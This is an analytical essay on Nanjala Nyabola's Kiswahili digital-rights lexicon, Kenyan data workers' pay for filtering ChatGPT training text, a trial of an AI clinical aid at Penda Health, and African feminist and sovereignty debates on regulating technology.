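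She then argues that people who lack words for privacy or surveillance cannot effectively contest laws about them. As evidence, she gives the kind of sentence campaigners used in 2019. One was "ni muhimu sana kulinda privacy yetu dhidi ya harakati za kuiba data yetu", or "it is very important to protect our privacy against efforts to steal our data". Another was "bila sheria inayopiga marufuku surveillance itakuwa ngumu kusimamisha utumizi mbovu wa data yetu", meaning that without a law banning surveillance it will be hard to stop the misuse of our data. Kiswahili already had an accepted form of "data" but, in her account, not of "privacy" or "surveillance", so listeners learned that there was something to protect or to fear but not what it was.

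Nyabola concludes from this that the failure to translate is "a predictable outcome of continued coloniality" rather than an oversight. If only English speakers can read a law, the state keeps the power to explain what it means. The state and companies can then extract data from people who have little say in its use and receive little of its value. At the 2022 panel she compared this to the colonial trade in raw materials, which foreigners took from Africa, processed elsewhere and sold back.

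Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, made a related argument in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020). Birhane focuses on technology companies that bring in AI tools built elsewhere and present them as solutions to African social problems. In Birhane's account, these companies seek profit, whereas colonial states sought political control. Nyabola puts more of the blame on the Kenyan government, which writes the laws and runs the websites.

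The premise about missing words is the weakest step in Nyabola's argument, because some of the words already existed. Defenders Coalition's *Uchunguzi wa Utambuzi* (2021), a Kiswahili report on human rights defenders, used *faragha* for privacy and *ufuatiliaji* for monitoring. Paradigm Initiative (2021), an African digital rights group, had published a Kiswahili report on data protection authorities, so Nyabola also goes too far when she writes that reports on digital rights in Kenya were available only in English. Campaigners did lack an agreed vocabulary that ordinary people knew.

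Tanzania is a rough test of how much vocabulary matters. Its government works largely in Kiswahili, and an institute at the University of Dar es Salaam keeps the technical vocabulary up to date. Yet Tanzanians were behind Kenyans on digital rights, which suggests that words were not the main obstacle. Tanzania's data protection law came into force only in May 2023, according to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Tanzania*, more than three years after Kenya's. The country now has complaint rules in Kiswahili, the Government of Tanzania's *Kanuni za Taratibu za Kushughulikia Malalamiko* (2023). But in HabariLeo's *Kutotekelezwa matakwa sheria ya PDPA ni hatari*, the head of the regulator says some institutions still collect personal data without following the law. Nyabola noticed the same gap between the two countries and attributed it partly to a lack of major court challenges in Tanzania. Her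 explanation is a good one, but it implies that words are most useful to people who also have courts, and organisations willing to fight in them.

Kenyans contest the misuse of their data. The country's data regulator had received 9,061 complaints and issued 184 compensation orders by January 2026, according to allAfrica's *ODPC Issues 184 Compensation Orders to Data Protection Complainants* (2026). Those totals leave out anyone who did not complain because they could not follow the law in English, the group Nyabola is worried about.

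Nyabola cites mobile money as a positive example. Kenyan phone companies let customers use their SIM menus in English or Kiswahili, and she treats the popularity of M-Pesa as a sign of what translation can do. M-Pesa had other attractions, above all that it moved money cheaply to people without bank accounts, so its success does not show how much language mattered. But it does make it harder for the government to argue that translation is impractical.

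### Making 52 words

Nyabola started the Kiswahili Digital Rights Project with a grant she received through her Stanford fellowship in December 2020. Over about a year, the linguist Kimani Njogu led online workshops with Kiswahili scholars, journalists and specialists in online terminology. Quartz's *Kiswahili tech terms are pushing for digital rights in Africa* reports that the group included speakers of three regional dialects as well as the standard Kiswahili taught in schools. Speakers of Sheng, the fast-changing urban mixture that many young Kenyans prefer, also took part. They checked whether Sheng already had a word for each term and pressed for vocabulary that people would use.

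The experts began with an English definition of each term. Where Kiswahili had a related word, they built on it. For surveillance they settled on *udukizi*, which Nyabola traced to a verb for coveting what somebody else has. Where people already knew the English term, the experts adapted its sound and spelling to Kiswahili, a practice called *utohozi*, so "algorithm" became *alogaridhimu*. For other terms, they had to invent a word or start from one that Tanzanian scholars had coined but few people used.

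The result was *Msamiati wa Teknolojia Dijitali* (Chimerah, Juma and colleagues, 2023), a lexicon of 52 terms with definitions in both languages. Data privacy is *faragha data*, artificial intelligence is *akili unde*, and a deepfake is *ughushi mbizi*. Several entries cover tools for disabled people, such as screen readers and Braille displays. The entry for algorithmic bias gives the example of software that translates a neutral pronoun as "he" by default, which matters to Kiswahili speakers because their pronouns do not mark gender.

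Nyabola wanted the words to reach people outside the university, so the project turned them into flashcards that doubled as playing cards and gave them away. It also ran three half-day workshops for a total of 54 teachers, with support from Amnesty Kenya and the Canadian High Commission. Teachers called the sessions engaging and were frustrated at how little they had known about technology their students used every day. The project also planned workshops in Tanzania but lacked the money to hold them.

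Nyabola also used fiction to get the words into circulation. In The Conversation's *New Kiswahili science fiction award charts a path for African languages*, Lizzy Attree, who helped run the Mabati-Cornell prize for Kiswahili literature, recalled that Nyabola came with the idea and the funding for a short story award. The Nyabola Prize offered $1,000 for the best science or speculative fiction that used the vocabulary of technology. It drew more than 147 entries, according to Brittle Paper's *Nyabola Prize for Science and Speculative Fiction Announces Inaugural Shortlist* (2021), and six of the ten shortlisted writers were Tanzanian.

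Nyabola had less success with newspapers. *Taifa Leo*, Kenya's main Kiswahili daily, published her opinion piece about political parties that had registered people as members without their consent. The paper then stopped communicating with her, although she had offered to write for free. She says the reasons remain unclear. She thinks the Kiswahili press rarely covers technology or difficult political questions, and that powerful people benefit from keeping Kiswahili speakers less informed. The episode is consistent with that suspicion, but editors may ignore a contributor for many reasons.

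The project recorded what it produced and who attended. It did not measure whether teachers passed the words on, whether students remembered them, or whether anyone who learned them became more likely to challenge a law. Nyabola was still planning workshops to examine effectiveness when she wrote the paper. She had held back partly on principle, telling the 2022 panel that she gave the cards away "with no expectation of use" because donors' demands for 50-page reports distort projects in Africa. Her complaint about donors is reasonable, but without evidence of the cards' effects, her hypothesis about language and public awareness remains untested.

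Njogu told Quartz that a term is useful only if people use it, and by that standard the early signs are mixed. Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC) would be an obvious user. In its public leaflet *Data Protection in Kenya* (2024), someone asks, "Najua aje personal data yangu iko safe with data controllers na processors?" (How do I know my personal data is safe with data controllers and processors?). Campaigners had used the same mixture of Kiswahili and English five years earlier. The ODPC's *Data Subjects Rights and Complaints Procedure* (2025) is clearly better because it lists each right in both languages, including the right to refuse a decision made by a machine alone. But it still introduces its subject with the English words "personal data" before giving *data yako binafsi*. The regulator may have mixed the languages on purpose, because many young Kenyans talk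 that way.

The clearest sign of the project's influence is outside Kiswahili. Abdimalik and Chonka (2023), in *Somali Digital Rights Lexicon*, credit Nyabola's project as the inspiration for a similar list in Somali. She had expected Kiswahili to serve as a bridge to other African languages, mainly because it shares its grammar with the rest of the large Bantu family. Somali belongs to a different family, so the project influenced the Somali list through its method rather than through a shared grammar.

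### Whose Kiswahili, and why not English?

Promoting one large African language can harm smaller ones. Nyabola's paper raises this objection, citing Amharic, which Ethiopian rulers imposed on other peoples. Kiswahili has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Kathleen Siminyu, a Kenyan specialist in language technology who spoke on the 2022 panel, explained that missionaries chose the dialect that became standard Kiswahili without consulting the Swahili people. Teachers still correct children from the coast for speaking as their families do, and some dialects are close to extinction. Nyabola told the panel that people had complained to her about the project's choice of dialect and asked why she had not used Sheng.

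The paper also considers the view that English no longer belongs to the colonisers. Chinua Achebe, the Nigerian novelist, thought European languages gave Africa's new states a chance to build national literatures. Later linguists pointed out that Africans have changed these languages enough for some varieties to count as separate dialects. On this view, a Nairobi activist who says "privacy" in the middle of a Kiswahili sentence is speaking a Kenyan language.

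Nyabola replies that neither objection addresses Ngũgĩ's central point, that colonisers imposed their languages by force as part of a wider violence. She argues that because English became dominant through colonisation, undoing colonisation must involve African languages somehow. She adds, following the anti-colonial writer Frantz Fanon, that decolonisation is bound to be disorderly. Nyabola (2024) concedes more in *Citizenship, language and digital rights*, where she accepts that Kiswahili has its own history of domination and does not present it as the only suitable language.

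The reply explains how English came to dominate but does not settle what Kenyans should do about it now. A language can have a violent history and still be the one in which a particular teenager best understands a privacy notice. Her practical case is stronger, because millions of Kenyans understand Kiswahili better than English, and translating a law for them takes nothing from those who prefer English. The worry about smaller languages is harder to answer, and Nyabola seems to feel it. She told the panel that the logical place to start would be the language most likely to disappear, even if it had four speakers, and she blamed commercial interest for people starting with the biggest. Her own project also started with the biggest, though its aim was to reach more people, not to make a profit.

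More African-language data can also enable the extraction she objects to. Sabelo Mhlambi, another panellist, warned that companies could use language data to watch a language's speakers, and that Africans would see little of the profit. Siminyu described how Māori groups recorded their language to preserve it, then insisted on owning the recordings when companies wanted them. Nyabola's project avoids most of this danger because it gives people 52 words for arguing about technology and does not collect their speech.

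### Filtering text for ChatGPT

The 2024 paper calls economic systems colonial if they treat people in poorer countries mainly as labour and their land mainly as raw materials. Nyabola had already written about a Kenyan example of such labour. In January 2023 the journalist Billy Perrigo revealed in *Time* that OpenAI had used workers in Nairobi to make ChatGPT less toxic. Nyabola responded that month in an Al Jazeera essay that compared such work to a sweatshop. She also discussed it in *The human cost of ChatGPT*, on Al Jazeera's podcast The Take, and in Sunday Dispatch's *The hidden exploitation behind Artifical Intelligence*, which was about the class and racial divide in digital work.

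A language model trained on text from the internet learns to reproduce the abuse in that text. To prevent this, OpenAI needed a second system that could recognise hateful, violent and sexual text, trained on examples labelled by people. OpenAI hired Sama, a San Francisco company with staff in Kenya, Uganda and India, to supply the labels. Sama's labellers were data workers, people paid to label, filter or rate material for AI systems and online platforms. One of them told *Time* that the passages he read stayed in his mind all week, and he described the work as torture.

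Sama's workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, according to the *Time* text reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid workers*. BigDATAwire reports that the most junior workers received a basic $170 a month, a bonus of up to $70 and some commission for speed and accuracy. Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think* reports that OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour on contracts worth $200,000.

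Sama disputed parts of this. Three workers said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the figure at 70. The company said workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, that the $12.50 also covered supervisors and overheads, and that counselling was available. OpenAI said that filtering harmful material was necessary to build safe systems, and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. Sama ended the work in February 2022, eight months early, after OpenAI also asked it to collect disturbing images, some of them illegal in the United States.

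### Is "sweatshop" fair?

Defenders of sweatshops argue that people who take hard, badly paid jobs have usually judged them better than their alternatives, so eliminating those jobs hurts them. Some of the evidence from Nairobi supports this. When Sama cancelled the contract, most of the workers moved to lower-paid projects and others lost their jobs. Quartz's *OpenAI underpaid 200 Kenyans to perfect ChatGPT* compares their pay with California's minimum wage, but jobs in California were not among the workers' alternatives.

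*Time* reported that the legal minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour, more than the lowest rate either *Time* or Sama gave for reading descriptions of child abuse. Sama's figures are after tax, while legal minimums are normally stated before tax, so the comparison is inexact. Even so, the most junior workers seem to have received little or no extra pay over ordinary office work for the risk to their mental health. They also could not easily have worked out in advance how much extra pay that risk warranted, because the damage builds up over months.

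The defenders also compare the job with having no job, but OpenAI could have paid for a better one. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours of work. Paying workers another $2 an hour would have at least doubled most of the reported wages and added about $32,000 to the bill, which would hardly have driven OpenAI away.

Sama says it has helped lift more than 50,000 people out of poverty through "impact sourcing", the practice of hiring disadvantaged people for outsourced work. Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023), in *The poverty of ethical AI*, visited three of its centres in Kenya and Uganda to check such claims and heard alarming accounts of low wages. Their interviews undermine Sama's use of the word "ethical", but they do not show what the same people would have earned elsewhere, so Sama may still have raised their incomes. On this evidence, Nyabola's comparison fairly describes the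 pay and conditions, but it does not follow that Kenya would be better off without the work.

### Workers organise

The workers' own organisations mostly want to keep the jobs and improve them. Richard Mathenge, who led a team on the OpenAI project, became a prominent voice of Techworker Community Africa. The group's *Recent Highlights & Global Press* page collects coverage of the ChatGPT workers. In July 2023 Mathenge and other former Sama employees petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate their treatment.

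Nation's *Need to protect tech workers* describes a case that 184 Facebook moderators brought against Meta, Facebook's owner, and the outsourcing firm that employed them. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a foreign company. The Court of Appeal rejected this in September 2024 and let the moderators' claims proceed. It ruled only on jurisdiction, not on whether Meta had mistreated anyone, but the decision means that foreign technology companies can no longer assume that hiring through a contractor keeps them out of Kenyan courts.

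Much data work has moved from offices like Sama's, where employees had a payslip and a fixed monthly wage, to websites that pay by the task, which makes wages less predictable. Futurism cites an AFP report that Remotasks, a subsidiary of the American company Scale AI, paid roughly one US cent for tasks that could take hours. Ephantus Kanyugi of Kenya's Data Labelers Association told AFP that people worked up to 20 hours a day and sometimes received nothing. He called it "modern slavery", which is a stronger term than Nyabola's but a less accurate one, since these workers can leave.

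The Kenyan government is counting on more of this work. Its AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 presents the industry as a source of jobs, according to Fairwork (2025), an Oxford-based project that rates working conditions. Fairwork, which published a new report on Sama in December 2025, puts unemployment among Kenyans aged 15 to 24 at 11.9 per cent. Joan Kinyua of the Data Labelers Association told the AI Now Institute, an American research group, that when officials talk about training people for the future, they mean engineers and ignore labellers, whose work has existed for ten years. She wants companies to be open about their supply chains, pay fairly and respect basic rights.

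The association has since written its own standards for decent working conditions and drawn attention to mental health. One of its organisers said in Kalia's (2026) *Data work under Big Tech is a form of modern slavery* that "it's not a crime to have a win-win situation". The association also wants to organise with workers in India and the Philippines, where most of the world's data workers live. It has a practical reason to do so, because companies can respond to higher wages in Nairobi by moving work to Manila.

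## An African feminist approach to regulating technology and AI, 2025–2026

By August 2025, Nyabola had spent three years developing an African feminist philosophy for regulating digital technology. African feminism is a family of traditions of thought about gender, power and community. She described the project in an interview with The Republic (2025).

### Leapfrogging and the question of need

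Nyabola told the magazine that people too often treat technology in Africa as "agentic in itself", something that moves and fixes things while Africans stand by. She objected to the phrase "digital transformation" in 2021 for much the same reason. She wants to see African agency "for good or for bad", so that Africans would answer for poor choices as well as take credit for good ones.

For the same reason, she rejects leapfrogging, the idea that poorer countries can use new technology to skip stages of development. She calls it a "magic wand" that is supposed to solve Africans' problems without their participation. The best counterexample is M-Pesa, which spread in Kenya without first needing bank branches. Kenyans could skip that stage because they had already built several others: people owned phones, shopkeepers were willing to take in and pay out cash, and the regulator was willing to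 allow it. The example supports the claim that leapfrogging sometimes happens, but it gives a government little guidance on how to repeat it.

The idea of leapfrogging remains popular, though its defenders have become more careful. In *How Africa can re-imagine its artificial intelligence future*, Del Monaco, Thigo and Massally (2026) count it among the main questions about AI on the continent, but they also ask what foundations a country must build first.

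The interviewer summed up Nyabola's challenge by asking whether AI is the future Africa needs. Some large funders now share part of her caution. Paulin Basinga, the Gates Foundation's Africa director, told a Nairobi audience that "it is not every time you need to deploy AI", according to allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Africa Chief Dr. Basinga Urges Africa to Prioritise Practical Ai* (2026). The interviewer's question is too broad to answer for a whole continent, but researchers have tested it for one task in Nairobi.

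### An AI aid in Nairobi's clinics

Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, do most of the work at Penda Health's clinics. The company used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to build a tool called AI Consult into its electronic medical records. When an officer finishes typing a diagnosis or prescription, the model checks it using instructions that include Kenyan guidelines and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The officer can ignore a yellow signal and has to read and acknowledge a red one, but still makes all the decisions.

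*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who reviewed the notes found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it, or one treatment error avoided in about every 14 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of the AI group's patients said they were not feeling better, against 4.3 per cent of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Many of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, which both had an interest in a good result.

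In a later, stricter test, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool, enrolled 9,691 patients and checked on them after 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool. The plausible range was from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so the benefit could be modest or nil. Expert reviewers rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as better. The model cost four US cents a patient to run, and the AI group saved 15 cents a patient on antibiotics.

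The tool may also help in cases too rare for a trial of this size to detect. An officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that, thanks to AI Consult, she referred a baby with a heart defect whom she would otherwise have sent home.

These results count against any general claim that Africa has no need of AI, though Nyabola only raised this as a question. They fit her views on leapfrogging rather well. Penda introduced electronic records in 2017 and simple rule-based reminders two or three years later. Its clinicians' adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40 per cent to over 90 per cent within a year of the reminders, while other quality work was also going on. Most of that improvement came before Penda used a language model. The first version of AI Consult required clinicians to click a button, and they used it in only about 60 per cent of visits, so Penda redesigned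 it with them.

Even in the trial, officers fully followed the advice in only a fifth of the red alerts that experts reviewed, though the experts judged more than nine in ten of those alerts safe or mostly safe. The clinicians' own decisions mattered, as Nyabola would expect, and sometimes reduced the benefit.

Agweyu and colleagues caution that Penda is a private urban network with regular audits. A rural public clinic has more room to improve, but it may lack the records and connections the tool depends on. GPT-4o was also old by the time the results came out, and a newer model might do better.

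### The water bearers

Nyabola's most distinctive argument in the interview concerns the rural African women she calls "water bearers". Suppose you have to walk 35 kilometres for two litres of drinking water, she said, and someone asks you to design an AI system. Water "is not going to be an afterthought". The distance is there for effect, but the reasoning behind it can be set out in steps:

- People who struggle to get water would consider an AI system's water use from the start.
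- Rural African women carry the heaviest burden of AI's environmental costs.
- These women have no part in designing AI.
- Their absence explains why designers leave water until the technology has become popular.

AI uses water mainly because data centre servers run hot, and many operators cool them by evaporating water. Closed cooling systems consume much less water but usually use more electricity.

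The claim about priorities is plausible, since people plan around what they lack. But a designer's experience is only one influence on a design. A water bearer who joined a large AI company would work within the same budget as her colleagues, and evaporating water is often the cheaper way to cool a building. She would be more likely to raise the problem of water use, but somebody else would probably decide what to do about it.

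It is harder to show that rural African women are harmed most. According to the Institute for Security Studies' *Data centre investments are a gamble for Africa*, 39 African countries have at least one data centre, but most of the continent's centres are in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, and demand is concentrated in cities and on the coast. The United States has more than 4,000 centres. The institute describes how host communities worldwide have complained about depleted water reserves, but it does not single out an African one. For now, the direct strain on water probably affects mostly people who live near data centres on other continents.

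Climate change is a less direct cause of the same harm. The institute quotes an estimate that data centres' growing demand for electricity could add up to 500 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions by 2035. Even if that is a yearly figure, it is only a little over 1 per cent of what the world now emits from fossil fuels. Drought is especially hard on women who fetch water, but AI is still a small part of its cause.

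This premise could become truer as Africa builds more data centres. Analysts cited by the institute think the continent needs at least 700 more, which would roughly triple the current number. Kenya has agreed to a $1 billion facility north of Nairobi with Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. The people around such a site are affected by how much water it takes, from which source, and who else depends on that source. Nyabola's argument is a good reason to demand this information before construction starts.

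Nyabola's claim about who designs AI is better supported. In a companion article published the same day, The Republic (2025) argued that Africa remains sidelined in AI's design although its labour and resources help make AI possible. The Nairobi workers who filtered text for ChatGPT, for example, did not decide how the system would work. But Africans do design AI systems. Penda's clinicians helped shape AI Consult, and Kate Kallot, the founder of the Kenyan company Amini, is building AI infrastructure in Africa, the Caribbean and Latin America. Kallot told the BBC's *The Interview* that poorer countries risk supplying valuable data while richer ones collect the rewards, a worry close to Nyabola's. Founders and clinicians in Nairobi still live very differently from rural women who carry water, so these examples limit Nyabola's claim but don't refute it.

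The last step of Nyabola's argument, that designers neglected water because African women weren't involved, is the weakest. People who live near data centres in rich countries complain about water too, and designers should have served them better if the absence of African women were the cause. A fuller explanation is that companies choose the site and the cooling system while the neighbours live with the results. This keeps most of Nyabola's point but changes the remedy. Giving local people a say over permits and water rights would help more than hiring engineers from more varied backgrounds.

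Governments can also raise the issue from outside the industry. Orwongo (2026) reports in *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules* that Kenya led other countries in adopting a resolution on AI governance at the UN Environment Assembly in December 2025.

### Who controls home-grown AI?

Many African governments respond to exclusion by pursuing digital sovereignty, which is a country's control over its own data, networks and technology. Under its AI strategy for 2025 to 2030, Kenya aims to go from consuming AI to being a net exporter of home-grown systems, according to Thiga's *Shaping the national discourse on artificial intelligence* (2026).

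Jani (2026), in *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty*, argues from research in Kenya that such projects can deepen the dependence they are meant to end. African companies such as Safaricom run the phone networks, but on foreign equipment. Chinese firms make most of the affordable phones, Google supplies the Android software on them, and American companies own most of the popular apps. Europe's data protection law is the main model for the rules. Training programmes leave this structure in place, and often prepare Kenyans for its lower-paid jobs, such as labelling data. Jani regards the hope of leapfrogging as an old development idea in new form. But Jani, like Nyabola, treats African governments as active participants who negotiate and help shape these deals.

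Building data centres at home does not solve the problem either. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American companies' servers remain subject to US authority wherever they are. The Institute for Security Studies adds that operators have to replace chips and servers every few years, and that about 600 million people in Africa have no electricity. It cites Lawrence Zhang, a Canadian policy expert, who would prioritise strict contracts, encryption and purchasing rules over costly new buildings.

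Penda's tool shows how a small organisation can keep some control. OpenAI supplies the model, but Penda wrote the instructions around it and designed the tool so that it could switch to another company's model. Being able to switch may give a Kenyan clinic more bargaining power than a local data centre full of foreign chips would give the state.

Local developers also work with little money. The Kenyan start-up Dira won an African AI contest in November 2026, and the first runner-up received $8,000 and some computing credits, according to Capital FM's *Kenyan startup Dira wins African AI challenge* (2026).

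### A philosophy behind every rule

In a book chapter on social media, *Can African Feminist Philosophy Inform a Holistic Multilateral Approach*, Nyabola (2026) argues that every attempt at regulation rests on a philosophy, even if its drafters never name it. According to the chapter's abstract, African countries regulate social media out of concern for "the survival of the Westphalian state" rather than for their people's wellbeing. A Westphalian state is one that claims supreme authority within its borders, a model named after the European peace treaties of 1648. Nyabola proposes African feminism as a way to resolve the contradictions that arise when African countries base their rules on Western philosophy.

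People who start from different values would write different laws, even if they never mention philosophy. Suppose a false rumour spreads online before an election. An official whose priority is keeping order will ask whether the rumour threatens the government, and may block the platform. A lawyer who starts from individual liberty will ask whose speech a block would restrict. Someone who starts from wellbeing will ask who gets hurt by the rumour and by the block, including the trader who loses her customers when WhatsApp goes down.

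It is less clear what African feminism would require of a regulator, and the abstract does not name specific rules. Other African feminists have suggested principles. At a University of Cape Town (2025) event, the Kenyan lawyer Irene Mwendwa and the scholar Ololade Faniyi discussed how autonomy, care and accountability could change the governance of AI and data. These principles are attractive but can conflict. For example, a regulator might want to remove posts out of care for women who face abuse online, but leave them up out of concern for autonomy.

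Omotoso (2026) complains that scholars have done little to theorise African feminist ethics. A 2023 volume meant as a guide to the key ideas of African ethics had only token chapters on feminism and sexualities that did not address its central questions. Nyabola therefore draws on a tradition that has not yet settled how to resolve such conflicts.

Human rights law offers a competing answer that is already in use. It requires a restriction to have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim and go no further than necessary. These tests are definite enough for a judge to apply, whereas almost any government can say it is protecting people's wellbeing. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights protects the rights of whole peoples as well as individuals, so this approach is not simply Western. African feminism could still improve the tests by making officials ask whose harm they have left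 out. It would work best as an addition to them, because replacing them would remove a protection that people can use in court.

### Whom do African states protect?

Recent shutdowns support Nyabola's claim about governments. In *Special Rapporteur on Freedom of Expression and Access to Information in Africa*, Topsy-Sonoo (2026) reviewed cases from November 2025 to May 2026 for the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which monitors the Charter. Uganda suspended public internet access on the eve of its January election. Gabon blocked Facebook, WhatsApp, TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, reportedly to stop false information. A nationwide shutdown in Tanzania made it hard to confirm how many people died in the unrest after the October 2025 election. A court in Mali sentenced Moussa Mara to two years in prison on charges that included undermining the credibility of the state, reportedly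 over a post on X.

Uganda began its long block on Facebook in 2021, after Facebook suspended accounts belonging to officials and ruling-party members for manipulating public debate, according to CIPESA's *Digital Access As A Tool To Defend Democracy*. The government seems to have been protecting the ruling party at least as much as the state.

A human rights monitor mostly hears about abuses, however, so Topsy-Sonoo's cases are not a fair sample of African regulation. Kenya is a mixed case, with a website-blocking power that the High Court struck down and a data regulator that orders compensation. Nyabola's claim describes many governments' behaviour in a crisis better than it does the work of African public bodies as a whole.

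Regional policy fits her claim less well. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy calls for coordinated, Africa-centred and responsible use of AI, according to The Standard's *Kenya must act now to secure its future in artificial intelligence* (2026). Those aims go beyond the survival of the state. But a strategy does not bind governments as a law does, and Nyabola's chapter is about social media, so the strategy is only indirect evidence against her claim.

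Kenya's Senate introduced an AI bill in February 2026. *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that a draft regional plan had reached ministers by November. According to Njaaga, in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*, a new African council will advise governments on public participation, local languages and data ownership. These topics are close to Nyabola's concerns, but the council cannot make governments follow its advice.

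The African Commission has gone further on platforms. In Resolution 630, published as ACHPR's *Resolution on developing Guidelines to assist States monitor technology companies* (2025), it said that content moderation should fully cover African languages, with enough human staff to review posts and appeals. It wants companies to assess the effect on human rights before they change their services, especially around elections, health crises and possible violence. It also wants Africans' access to platform data to match the best standards elsewhere. In March 2026 the Commission told governments to stop shutting down the internet during elections, according to ERC Africa (2026). This suggests that the Commission is not concerned mainly with the survival of governments.

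Resolution 630 also instructed Topsy-Sonoo to write guidelines that help states monitor platforms. Nyabola's warning matters most here, because some of the governments that would do the monitoring also shut down the internet. If the guidelines give them new powers without independent checks, they could target their critics with rules meant to protect the public. Moxii Africa (2026), a South African media monitoring group, reported that participants at consultations in February 2026 discussed an online ombudsman to handle complaints. An ombudsman would reduce the danger only if governments could not appoint or dismiss the person at will.

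The drafting also bears on her point about Western foundations. Namumba (2026), in *Information Integrity as Africa Shapes Digital Platforms Governance*, declares that Africa will no longer simply adopt other people's standards, and describes about 30 in-person consultations across the continent. Yet the European Union funded the work, under a project to put UNESCO's platform guidelines into practice. This complicates the claim of a clean break, though foreign funding does not make the result foreign. Gagliardone and Stremlau (2026), in *Expanding geographies of accountability*, likewise find more broadly that Africans are challenging large technology companies with growing confidence, but that this has not yet produced policies that escape old forms of dependence. The Commission reviewed the draft guidelines in July 2026 and is taking public comments until 21 December.
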